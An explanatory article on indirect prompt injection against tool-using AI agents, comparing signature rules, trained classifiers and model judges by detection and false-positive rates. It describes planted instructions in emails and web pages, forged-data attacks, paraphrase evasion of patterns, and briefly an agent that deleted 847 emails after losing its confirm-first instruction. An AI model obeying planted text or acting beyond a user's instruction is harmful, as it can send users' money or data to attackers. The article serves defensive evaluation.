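# Why pattern matching and behavioural monitoring both fall short against prompt injection in tool-using AI agents

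## How hidden instructions reach an agent, and where a detector can look

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading what they return. The tools may search a mailbox, open a web page, run code or make a payment. Much of the text they return comes from strangers, since anyone can send an email, post a product review or put up a website. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants text where the agent will read it, in order to change what the agent does for its user. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes this from direct prompt injection, in which the hostile text arrives in the input itself, such as a user's message.

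Security products try to catch indirect injection by recognising the planted text, watching what the agent does, or both. How much each method can catch depends on where in the agent's working cycle it runs.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill in their inbox. The steps below follow the account in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026).

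1. The agent keeps a running text, its context, which at the start holds only the developer's instructions and a description of the tools. The software adds the user's request.
2. The software sends the whole context to the model, which returns a decision. Here it decides to search the inbox.
3. The software runs the search tool.
4. The tool returns an email, and the software adds this tool output to the context.
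5. The model receives the longer context and decides again. This time it calls the payment tool with a payee, an account number and an amount.

The cycle repeats until the model treats the task as complete and returns an answer. An attacker who writes the email cannot change the developer's instructions or the user's request, but does not need to. The email's text enters at step 4, and the model reads it together with everything else at step 5. The text can then affect which tool the model picks, which values it fills in and how it interprets later results.

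Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full statement of the problem. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application which retrieves outside text blurs the line between data and instructions, and they compared processing such text to running a stranger's code. They listed several ways to deliver malicious instructions: web pages that a search might retrieve, code in public repositories, emails sent straight to an assistant, and snippets that users paste in without reading. In a test on Bing Chat, which could read the page open in Microsoft's browser, instructions invisible to a human visitor still affected the model.

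A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that nothing in this process separates data from instructions. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed with parameterised queries. These set in advance which part is the command, so the database engine can never run a user's input as one. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares the problem to the old telephone network, where callers could whistle control signals down the line until the phone companies moved those signals to a separate channel. A language model has no separate channel for instructions. Developers can label tool outputs and train the model to give less weight to instructions inside them. This often works, but the label is more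 text in the same sequence, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow those instructions.

### One bill, two attacks

The bill payment can go wrong in two ways. In version A, a planted email sits in the inbox beside the real bill and explicitly tells the agent to transfer money to someone else. In version B, the attacker sends a plausible copy of the bill that contains a false account number but no instructions to the agent, and the agent pays it.

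Version A is an injection on any definition. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) defines the attack as an instruction injected into untrusted data, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise speaks of malicious instructions in the data or tools that a model uses. Choi and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. Let I be the agent's instructions, T the data that a tool generates itself (such as the sender's address), U the data that outsiders can write (such as the body of an email) and X the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. An instruction injection succeeds when

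LLM(I, T, U + X) ≈ LLM(I + X, T, U)

that is, when the model's output is nearly what it would have been had the attacker's text stood among the instructions.

Version B does not satisfy this. The model never mistakes an account number for an order; it does what the user asked, with the wrong number. Choi and colleagues have a second category, agent data injection, in which the attacker's text moves to a different place:

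LLM(I, T, U + X) ≈ LLM(I, T + X, U)

Here the model treats the attacker's words as something a trusted tool produced. Whether version B belongs in this category depends on why the agent believes the number. If the email makes the model think it came from the real supplier's address when the mail tool recorded a different one, the attack exploits the model's poor ability to track where text comes from. If the email is just a convincing forgery that an accounts clerk might well have paid too, the attack is invoice fraud.

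*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) suggests another way to classify version B. It distinguishes mistaking data for instructions from data-flow failures, in which content read through one tool ends up in another tool's parameters without the right provenance. Copying an account number from an unverified email into a payment is a data-flow failure if a rule requires account numbers to come from a better source. The paper treats manipulated judgement as a separate category, as when an academic paper's self-praise sways an AI reviewer.

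Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, reject the search for hidden instructions as a starting point. They give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The question is whether the approval took place, since the sentence contains no hidden command. They draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which whether a flow of information is proper depends on its sender, receiver, subject, type of information and the terms on which it passes. In their account, many attacks give false information about one of these factors that, if true, would make the action proper. Version A claims an authority that its author lacks, and version B misstates who will receive the money.

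Their test emails show why the text of an email isn't enough to determine whether an agent should act on it. In one, someone in a contracts department sends a marked-up supplier agreement and writes that an automated acknowledgement would be fine. The agent should send one if the user has told it to reply to legal correspondence, but the same email should get no reply if the user only wanted a summary of the inbox.

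Prompt injection can be defined by the planter's purpose, as text placed in what the agent reads so as to change what it does for its user. This definition covers both versions, so version B can be both an injection and a fraud. The narrower name for version B is task tampering, since it corrupts the user's own task instead of starting another. One can object that so broad a definition counts every lie an agent might believe as a prompt injection and turns a detector into a fact-checker. That is a reasonable objection to the terminology, but it matters less to someone choosing a product, because the user loses the same money either way. Published detection figures mostly concern attacks like version A, and a high score on those is little evidence of how well a detector handles version B.

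Real attacks can combine an instruction to the AI with false data for the person who reads its output. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports an example described by Barracuda, an email security company. Hidden text in an invoice email told the AI summarising the inbox to add a false priority item changing a vendor's payment details.

### Three places to put a detector

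A detector can screen a tool's output before it enters the agent's context. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, studies this arrangement: a small classifier scores every tool output, and if the score is too high, the software drops the output or stops the task and asks a human. This detector is easy to add because neither the agent nor the model has to change. In version A, the classifier can look for an explicit instruction. In version B, it has only an invoice with an account number, which the genuine bill also contains.

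The next opportunity comes after the model proposes a tool call and before the tool runs. Software can hold each call and compare the tool and its arguments with the user's request. Version A produces a payment to somebody the user never mentioned, which a check can detect however the email was worded. Version B produces the payment the user asked for, so a check can detect a problem only if it has the supplier's account number from another source, such as the record of earlier payments.

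A monitor can also follow the sequence of actions across the whole task. This helps when each step looks harmless alone, for example when an agent opens a confidential file and later sends a message to an outside address. Version A may show up as two payments in a task that called for one. Version B produces the same sequence as a legitimate payment, in which the agent searches, reads and then pays. By the time a suspicious pattern has formed, some of the actions in it have already run, and a bank transfer may be hard to reverse.

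### The rates, with examples

Five terms recur in studies of these detectors. Two of the examples come from Liu's tests on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks.

- Detection rate (also recall, or true-positive rate) is the share of injected inputs that a detector flags. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 300 of 432 injected tool outputs, or 69.4%, with its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms.
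- False-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. PIGuard, another small classifier, flagged 100 of 339 harmless tool outputs at its default threshold, or 29.5%.
- Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Against agents with state-of-the-art defences, Choi and colleagues measured at most 0.7% for planted instructions and up to 50% for planted data.
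- A static attack is a text fixed in advance, without regard to the defence it will meet. Static attacks on an email assistant that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested succeeded less than 1% of the time.
- An adaptive attacker revises the attack in response to the defence. On the same assistant, an automated loop that targeted the context of the request reached 96.7%.

The detection rate and the false-positive rate depend on each other. A detector usually returns a score, and whoever deploys it picks the threshold above which the software acts. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work, so a detection rate means little unless the false-positive rate is reported with it.

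False alarms also add up over a task, because an agent may read several tool outputs before it finishes and one flag is enough to stop it. PIGuard's false alarms on 29.5% of outputs would have halted 58 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, about 60%. One of those tasks was to update a password and pay a bill, and PIGuard gave the bank's plain confirmation of the new password its top score of 1.00.

Attack success is a separate quantity from detection. An agent may ignore an injection that the detector missed, in which case no harm follows.

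### How common planted instructions are

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers first matched pages against well-known injection phrases, then used the Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fit the page's subject, and finally checked the results by hand. They needed all three stages because most of the raw matches were harmless, many of them articles and research papers about prompt injection.

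Most of what remained was unsophisticated. Google found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to have assistants promote a business, and text meant to keep AI agents away. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and several tried to make the agent delete the files on its user's machine. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the page counts behind that percentage, so it doesn't show how common malicious pages were.

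*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the best count of injected instructions on web pages. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases and confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as real. These were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million, and site operators had planted four-fifths of them. Cases from two other search services brought the total to 15,387. Of these, 8,894 were meant to disrupt or degrade the AI system, mostly by making it produce rubbish, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets or system prompts. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance with the instructions peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to about 1% or less where the page's structure was preserved.

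Injections this rare are a problem for detectors. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate, run over a million such pages, would flag about 10,000 harmless pages and at most eight that contain injections. Khodayari and colleagues will have missed injections in unfamiliar wording, but the true number would have to be more than a thousand times their count before real alarms equalled false ones.

Newer scans also find few hostile cases. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 files that websites publish for AI systems to read. Ten matched the strictest test for injection, and four of those were genuine, which Common Crawl calls a lower bound. IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* reports that the security firm Signals Corps examined 217 million server responses from a later crawl and found nearly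 8,000 sites sending headers (technical fields that a browser does not display) addressed to AI systems. Only some of these headers were attempts to manipulate the AI systems.

Some attackers have begun to use hidden instructions to make money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. Planted instructions also appear in the tools themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools and data. Ox Security, which sells software-security products, found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it had already flagged as suspect. The figure does not cover all MCP servers.

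An average over the public web is a poor guide to the risk for one agent with access to a mailbox and a bank account. Web crawls contain no private email and little social media. A server can also recognise an AI agent by its request headers and send hostile instructions only to the agent, as Signals Corps demonstrated, while a crawler receives a harmless page. The two large phrase searches could have found only attacks like version A, because a false account number on an otherwise ordinary bill contains none of the phrases used in the searches.

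## Rules that match known attack text and dangerous commands

The phrase searches that found planted instructions on the public web can also serve as a defence. A signature rule specifies a fixed pattern, where to look for it, and how serious a match is. When an agent reads a page or proposes a command, software compares the text with every applicable rule and reports the matches.

### From a pattern to a verdict

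Adam Lin maintains Agent Threat Rules (ATR), an open collection of more than 400 such rules. According to Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*, ATR's format draws on Sigma, which security teams use to search event logs, and YARA, which they use to recognise malicious files. Each rule is a short file in YAML, a plain-text format that both people and programs can read.

The project's package page, Agent Threat Rules' *agent-threat-rules*, includes a sample rule with these parts:

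- Target: the rule applies to messages exchanged with MCP servers. An engine must not run it on other material, such as skill files, which hold instructions that extend an agent.
- Field: it inspects the content of each message.
- Pattern: a regular expression, which is a notation for describing text that can allow for optional words and ignore capital letters. This one matches a short order to disregard earlier instructions.
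- Severity: high, on a five-step scale from informational to critical.
- Tests: one sentence that must trigger the rule, and one that must not. The harmless sentence asks the reader to ignore a typo in an earlier message.

An ATR engine returns the identifier and severity of each rule that matched, and the product using the engine determines the response. For example, the plugin for ADK, Google's kit for building agents, halts the run or blocks the tool call.

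Sage, an open-source engine from Gen Digital, produces the decision itself. Gen Digital owns Norton and Avast, and both brands use Sage in their protection for AI agents. Gen Digital's *Sage* describes four steps:

1. The agent issues a tool call, such as a shell command (a line of text that the operating system executes), and Sage holds it before it runs.
2. Sage extracts the parts it can check: commands, web addresses, file paths, package names and certain kinds of content.
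3. It compares these with its local rules, looks up the addresses in a reputation service and checks the packages, all in parallel.
4. A decision engine combines the results into one of three verdicts. "Allow" lets the call run, "ask" pauses it for the user to review, and "deny" blocks it.

A Sage rule has much the same parts as an ATR rule, with two important additions. *Threat Rules*, a page of Sage's documentation, gives an example rule for commands that download a script and pass it straight to the shell. The rule has critical severity, a confidence of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an action of "block". Other rules may require the user's approval or only write to a log.

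According to Norton's *FAQ*, each layer of checks produces a signal with a confidence score, and the decision engine combines these signals, though Norton doesn't give the formula. What gets blocked also depends on whether the user chooses the "Selective" level, which blocks only high-confidence threats, or "Strict", which blocks every potentially risky action and interrupts more often.

Sage also fails open, so if an error occurs inside it, the tool call goes ahead. Gen Digital designed it this way so that security never breaks the user's workflow. As a result, an "allow" verdict can mean either that the checks found nothing or that they didn't finish.

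### Why commands are easier to check than prose

ATR's rules mostly concern text. Of the 421 rules in its table of categories, 172 target prompt injection and 105 target "agent manipulation", which includes role-play meant to loosen a model's restrictions. Sage initially focused on actions. Gen Digital's *Introducing Sage* (2026) announced over 200 rules covering command injection, exposed credentials, obfuscation, compromised software packages and persistence (ways for a malicious program to survive a restart). The two projects have since overlapped. A GitHub contribution proposed adding 27 ATR-derived rules for tool descriptions and skill files to Sage, on the grounds that Sage's existing rules caught an attack only once it had become a command. According to ATR, Gen Digital merged a rule pack in May 2026.

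Dangerous commands are easier to match than attack text because a computer has to execute them. A shell accepts only text that follows its grammar, and the programs it runs have fixed names and options. An attacker can word a request for a download in any number of ways, but the agent must turn it into one of a much smaller set of commands.

Web addresses and packages are easier still to check, because software doesn't have to interpret any prose. It can look up whether a reputation service lists an address as malicious, or whether a package exists in a public registry and when it was published. Avast gives the example of a package that appeared two hours earlier under a name one character away from a popular library's.

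These checks also work when there is no attacker. Agents sometimes try to install packages whose names they have made up, and a registry lookup catches this just as it catches a planted instruction to install a fake package.

Command rules can also miss attacks because shell languages offer many ways to write the same operation. Yang (2026) argues in *AgentTrust* that static guardrails on tool calls miss obfuscation and context that builds up over several steps. A reputation service has no record of a domain that an attacker has just registered.

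Legitimate software can also use a form of command that a rule forbids. Homebrew, a package manager, and Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, both have installers that people download and pass straight to the shell. Sage therefore keeps a list of trusted installer domains and suppresses the match for those. A malicious command can have the same form, so the decision depends on who owns the domain.

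A pattern can't show what the user wanted, either. Křoustek (2026), in *Gen Agent Trust Hub Introduces Agent Detection and Response*, reports that Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, had told her agent to confirm with her before it touched her email. During a long session, the agent lost that instruction when it compressed its context, then deleted 847 emails. Křoustek uses the incident to argue for checks at the moment of action. But a rule that matches deletions would treat these the same as deletions she had requested, unless it also had a record of her instruction.

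The bill payment is difficult for both rule sets. In version A, where the planted email orders a transfer, an ATR rule may match the wording. The payment that follows is an ordinary tool call, with no dangerous command, sensitive file or hostile address for Sage to find. Version B contains nothing for either rule set to match. As of May 2026, the README for Gen Digital's *Sage* listed MCP tool call interception as not yet implemented, so Sage would not have inspected a payment made through an MCP server.

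### What ATR's recall figures measure

ATR publishes its bad results as well as its good ones. The results below all come from the project's own tests in May 2026. Lin has a commercial interest in them because he also founded PanGuard, a company that sells an implementation of ATR, as he discloses in the Manifund funding appeal *Agent Threat Rules*.

| Corpus | What it contains | Samples | Recall |
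|---|---|---|---|
| garak, in-the-wild set | Jailbreak prompts that people have circulated | 650 | 98.0% |
| HackAPrompt | Entries from a public prompt-hacking contest | 4,780 | 66.0% |
| PINT | Prompt injections and benign text | 850 | 63.2% |
| garak, full set | All 23 families of test in NVIDIA's tool for probing models | 3,475 | 38.5% |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests | 100 | 5.0% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 400 | 2.5% |
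| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 520 | 1.3% |
| PromptInject | Prompts that try to override an application's instructions | 1,080 | 0.0% |
| PromptBench | Task prompts altered with typos, synonyms and similar changes | 3,280 | 0.0% |

The three rows of harmful requests provide almost no evidence about injection detection. Their samples, such as requests for how to make a bomb, test whether a model refuses. A person who asks for something dangerous in plain words isn't injecting anything, so an injection rule shouldn't match the request. ATR gives this explanation itself, and it is sound for these three rows.

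ATR also reports 99.1% recall on 4,957 red-team attempts from Anthropic, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. Many such attempts are plain harmful requests, like those in AdvBench. If regular expressions can't recognise these requests in AdvBench, it is unclear how they recognise nearly all of the red-team attempts.

The zero on PromptInject is better evidence about injection than the zero on PromptBench. ATR describes both as academic sets of adversarial paraphrases that its patterns cannot match. PromptInject contains attempts to override instructions, and the rules missed all 1,080. PromptBench mainly tests whether a model still performs ordinary tasks when the prompt's wording is altered, so its zero, like the AdvBench figure, is weak evidence about injection.

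ATR's recall on garak depends heavily on which part of the corpus one counts. The in-the-wild set consists of jailbreaks, which users type to get round a model's restrictions. Popular jailbreaks spread by copying, so signatures should do well on them. ATR also lists this family of prompts among those its rules catch, so its developers evidently knew the material. Recall falls to 38.5% on the full set, which includes families that ATR deliberately doesn't target. The project acknowledges that it publicly cites the figure for the narrower set.

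Lin told Help Net Security that every rule in the evaluations with recall of 5% or less had passed its own positive and negative tests. Such tests show that a rule matches the examples its author had in mind, but they can't measure how much of an attacker's vocabulary those examples leave out.

None of these rows gives separate results for instructions planted in emails or web pages, which a buyer worried about indirect injection would want. The closest result comes from a benchmark of 498 skill files, which an agent also reads as outside content. ATR reports 100% recall and a 0.20% false-positive rate on it, but the project assembled the benchmark itself.

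### The limits of fixed wording

A signature rule matches particular wording, but an attacker can give the same instruction in other words. Agent Threat Rules' *Research* acknowledges that semantically equivalent rephrasing can get past any regular expression. The same page describes every pattern as English-only, so an attack in Spanish or Arabic would pass undetected. The project has since added rules for Chinese, Japanese and Korean attacks, and others for text in several encodings. Such additions can't cover every form, because a language has no limit on the ways to express an order, and a model that reads many languages and encodings can follow the order in most of them.

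Broader patterns only partly solve this. A rule that matched any request to change course would catch far more attacks, but it would also flag a large share of ordinary business email. ATR uses narrow patterns to avoid such false positives, even though they miss more attacks. On PINT, 99.7% of its flags were correct, but it missed more than a third of the injections.

An earlier version of Agent Threat Rules' *agent-threat-rules* compared the rules to antivirus signatures. The comparison holds in several respects, since both start from a known example, need constant updates, and use one victim's experience to protect everyone else. Malware authors have also long varied their files to escape recognition.

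Pattern matching works less well on prompt injections than on malware because injections are easier to vary and less distinctive. Changing a malicious program without breaking it takes some skill or a special tool, but anyone can reword a sentence, and a language model can do it thousands of times. A virus may also contain a run of bytes that almost never occurs in innocent files, whereas an injection consists of words that innocent people use every day.

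In SQL injection, as in prompt injection, an attacker slips a command in with the data. But a database query has a formal grammar, so a program can parse the query with the user's input in place and check whether the input remained a single value or changed the command's structure. Parameterised queries make this check unnecessary.

No parser can do this for an email, because English has no grammatical form reserved for instructions to a machine. The email claiming that a head of department had approved a refund was grammatically a statement, but it could prompt an agent to act just as well as an order could. Shell commands do have a grammar, so software can often work out what a command would do, but not whether the user wanted it done.

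### False alarms on writing about attacks

Rules that match attack phrases also match harmless text that quotes them. CloneGuard, a detector that combines regular expressions with a trained classifier, lists security documentation, research files and write-ups of hacking competitions among its known sources of false positives. ATR's package page prints the phrase that its sample rule matches, so an agent that fetched the page through an MCP server would set off the rule.

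In both large web searches described earlier, most of the phrase matches were not real injections. The researchers could sort the matches afterwards, but an agent in the middle of a task has to stop, ask the user or carry on.

Security staff are the most likely to encounter these alarms because their work involves reading about attacks. Exempting certain files or sites reduces the alarms, but it also leaves any text an attacker plants there unchecked.

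ATR's published false-positive rates don't help much in estimating the size of the problem. The table shows 0.0% for most corpora, but the rate is undefined for a corpus that contains only attacks, and the project enters zero there by convention. The 0.0% for PINT can't be right, because a precision of 99.7% requires at least one false alarm, and one false alarm among no more than 850 samples is a rate above 0.1%.

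In April 2026, ATR ran its rules over 96,096 real skills from public registries and flagged 1.35% of them, or about 1,300. The project confirmed 751 of those (57.7%) as malware. The true precision could be higher, because the rest may include unconfirmed malware. It is unknown how many malicious skills the rules missed, because nobody labelled the skills that weren't flagged.

### The case for keeping the rules

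Despite these limits, there are practical reasons to use signature rules. The ADK plugin checks messages without a model call, network connection or API key, and the same text always produces the same result. When a rule blocks something by mistake, an engineer can find the pattern in the file and correct it. Sage's rule format lets maintainers give a rule an expiry date or switch it off without deleting it.

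Arcjet's *AI agent security* recommends first running rules that take little compute and are easy to inspect, then using a second model to judge the action. Arcjet sells security software, but its reasoning is easy to check. A second model adds delay and cost, and an attacker can try to inject instructions into it too. A regular expression can miss an attack, but it can't be made to follow injected instructions.

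Rules are also quick to write once somebody has seen an attack. In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two vulnerabilities in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. Four days later, Microsoft's Copilot coding agent opened a request in another Microsoft project for tests that assumed ATR could detect the attacks. ATR published two new rules 2 hours and 16 minutes later, and they matched two of the four test cases.

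The strongest argument for these rules is that many attackers repeat themselves. A single rule can catch the same malicious skill uploaded under 50 names, and the 751 confirmed specimens show that crude attacks reach public registries. Blocking them takes little effort and leaves fewer cases for slower checks. It does not stop an attacker who writes new text for one target, and ATR advises users to combine its rules with sandboxes, controls on credentials and human approval for high-risk actions. Gen Digital's *Gen Sage* pairs the rules with a trained model for web content that an agent fetches.

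## Trained detectors that screen what the agent reads

A hand-written signature rule fails when an attacker words an instruction in a new way. Trained detectors are meant to catch reworded attacks. Their developers collect texts labelled as injected or benign and train the detector until its scores match the labels. If this goes well, the detector also gives high scores to attacks that were not in the collection.

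### From text to score

Most trained detectors are small language models that return a number instead of prose. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents resistant to injection, describes how one of them, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, runs inside an agent. The detector gives each new tool output a score between 0 and 1. If the score is on the safe side of 0.5, the agent receives the output unchanged. Otherwise, the software replaces the entire output with a notice that it has omitted the data.

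Blocking a whole tool output removes genuine content along with the attack. If a mail tool returns ten emails in one output and one of them contains an injection, the agent loses all ten.

Meta's *Prompt Guard* page gives example scores of 0.001 for a two-word greeting and 1.000 for an order to ignore earlier instructions followed by a harmful request. Such scores can't in general be the probability that a text is an attack, because that probability also depends on how common attacks are in whatever the agent reads.

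The labels determine what the detector learns to flag. The first Prompt Guard had separate labels for jailbreaks and injections. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* advised developers to apply both to third-party content, where they wouldn't expect text that resembles a prompt, and only the jailbreak label to what users type. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* explains that version 2 dropped the injection label because Meta found that objective too broad to be useful. Version 2 flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. The planted email in version A of the bill payment fits that description if it tells the agent to disregard the user, but less clearly if it only asks for a transfer. The forged bill in version B doesn't fit it.

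### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of 0.5 gives equal weight to false alarms and missed attacks. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue in *PromptShield* that this is wrong for a detector that mostly reads harmless text. They recommend choosing a tolerable false-positive rate first. To get a rate of 1%, a developer scores a large set of benign texts and sets the threshold so that only 1% of them score above it. The detection rate is the share of attacks that score above the same threshold.

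In their test, the first Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of injections and flagged 2.9% of benign texts at a threshold of 0.5. Some benign texts scored close to the maximum, so getting the false-positive rate down to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, and detection fell to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% detection at the same false-positive rate on its own test data. The model is now two years old, so these figures are weak evidence about current products.

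Many papers summarise a detector by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign text. The AUC covers every threshold, including those that would block half of all legitimate work. In the comparison by Jacob and colleagues, Prompt Guard had a higher AUC than InjecGuard (0.874 versus 0.765). But when both were set to a 1% false positive rate, Prompt Guard caught only 12.8% of injections, compared with 20.4% for InjecGuard.

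### Length and format

Prompt Guard 2 can process 512 tokens at a time, which is a few hundred words. Many web pages and email threads are longer. Some detectors cut off the excess without scoring it. Meta recommends splitting long text into segments and scanning them in parallel. The software then usually acts on the highest score, so each additional segment raises the chance of a false alarm. Sheltron, a detector for agent inputs, uses overlapping segments, which helps when an instruction would otherwise be split between two segments.

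Even detectors that accept long texts can misclassify them. *PIShield* (2025) reports extremely high false-positive rates for three detectors on benign passages from two reading-comprehension datasets. One of the three was DataSentinel, which checks whether a text distracts a model from a task with a known answer. The paper proposes a competing detector, so the comparison isn't neutral.

Format also affects false-positive rates, as Liu found by altering benign texts without changing their meaning. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of README files (the introductory pages of software projects), but 5.6% after Liu removed the tables, badges and links. On AgentDojo, deleting the field names from tool outputs cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and left detection almost unchanged. Sheltron takes a label for each text's source, and changing that label from "other" to "tool result" for τ-bench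 outputs lowered its false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

These changes take little effort and improve results at the default threshold, but they didn't make a weak detector effective. With the field names removed and the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections.

A browser agent may receive the same web page as HTML, as simplified Markdown text or as an accessibility tree, the structured outline that screen readers use. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that includes every page in all of these forms, with the injection intact in each. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, caught 73.7% of attacks using its best single form and 87.7% when a flag on any of the three counted as a detection. Counting a flag on any form would also combine the false alarms from all three. Screenshots were harder for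 some models. GPT-5.4 nano did reasonably well on text but missed most attacks when it had only an image of the page.

### Asking a general model to judge the text

A developer can skip the training and ask an ordinary language model whether a text contains an injection. Liu's two judges received the user's request, one tool output, and a question: does the output try to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for? The answer had to be "Yes" or "No". Liu didn't use the word itself but the probability that the model assigned to each one just before answering:

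score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

This gives the judge a score between 0 and 1, so a developer can set a threshold as for any other detector. If the software reads only the word, there is no threshold to adjust, and the wording of the question determines how often the judge raises an alarm.

That wording can greatly affect the results. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gave the same Llama model four versions of the question. With the most cautious version, the model caught 11% of indirect injections with 1.4% false positives. With another, which told it to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% with 18.9% false positives, and flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. With the best version Fomin considered usable, it caught 46.0% with 3.5% false positives. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, and was comparing the judge with his own detector.

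Larger models do better but still raise many false alarms. Chen and colleagues, mostly at Perplexity or Purdue University, tested sixteen models, all but one of them general-purpose, on 18,350 web pages. Half of the pages contained an injection, and a deployed browser agent had encountered most of these injections on real sites. On HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14.3% of the clean ones, and its accuracy implies that it caught about 97% of the attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4.0% but caught roughly 80%. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for more than a quarter of the pages. If a developer counts those refusals as flags, its false-positive rate rises from 6.5% to 23.6%.

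Those rates may overstate the problem on ordinary websites. Each clean page is an attacked page with the injection removed, so the clean half consists of the kinds of page that attract injections, many of them forums and shared documents.

A separate check has some value even if the judge and the agent are the same model, because recognising an attack when asked and resisting it in the middle of a job are different abilities. In 74% of the cases where a model in this study followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged that page as an attack in the separate test. The check costs between about $19 and $181 per thousand pages with the frontier models, against $0.18 with a small trained detector.

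Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, screen tool results with a general model that isn't asked to recognise attacks. In one variant, the model states before each tool call what data it needs and in what format, then extracts only that data from the output, so text that doesn't fit never reaches the agent. When the agent needs a whole email or document, the other variant shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the software rejects the text or has the model remove the part that caused the call.

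Together, the two variants kept attack success below 1% on AgentDojo against three fixed attack templates, though agents completed only a moderate share of their tasks. Neither variant would stop version B, because a false account number has the right format and a bill with no instruction gives the model no new reason to call a tool. The second variant could also reject legitimate mail, since a colleague's request to book a room may trigger a tool call just as an attacker's would.

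### Fifteen detectors on real tool outputs

Liu, of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, tested whether benchmark scores predict how a detector performs inside an agent. The October 2026 preprint covers fifteen detectors and the two judges described above. Most of the detectors are popular downloads from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and the others are newer releases built for agents.

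Liu needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its tasks, and so does τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu executed those calls without a language model or any attack, and recorded 339 clean outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench.

To get injected outputs, Liu planted an attack in the simulated data, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean run. Liu had first searched for the attack's wording, but AgentDojo breaks long lines when it writes out a record, so the search labelled every output containing one of the attacks as benign. τ-bench has no attacks of its own, so Liu took some from another benchmark, InjecAgent, and put them in product names, which a marketplace seller could write.

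The third test set was BIPIA, an injection benchmark made of emails, tables and programming answers. Developers often cite it when comparing detectors, but its texts aren't the records that an agent's tools return.

The first three columns of figures below show detection with each threshold set for 1% false positives. The last two show false positives on clean outputs at the default threshold.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench |
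|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
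| Qwen judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | – | 4.4% |
| Llama judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | – | 5.4% |

A buyer who relied on BIPIA would pick PIGuard, which misses nearly every attack on AgentDojo at this threshold. Even the two agent benchmarks give different results for Prismor and Sheltron. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. With fifteen detectors, a coefficient of 0.28 could easily be due to chance.

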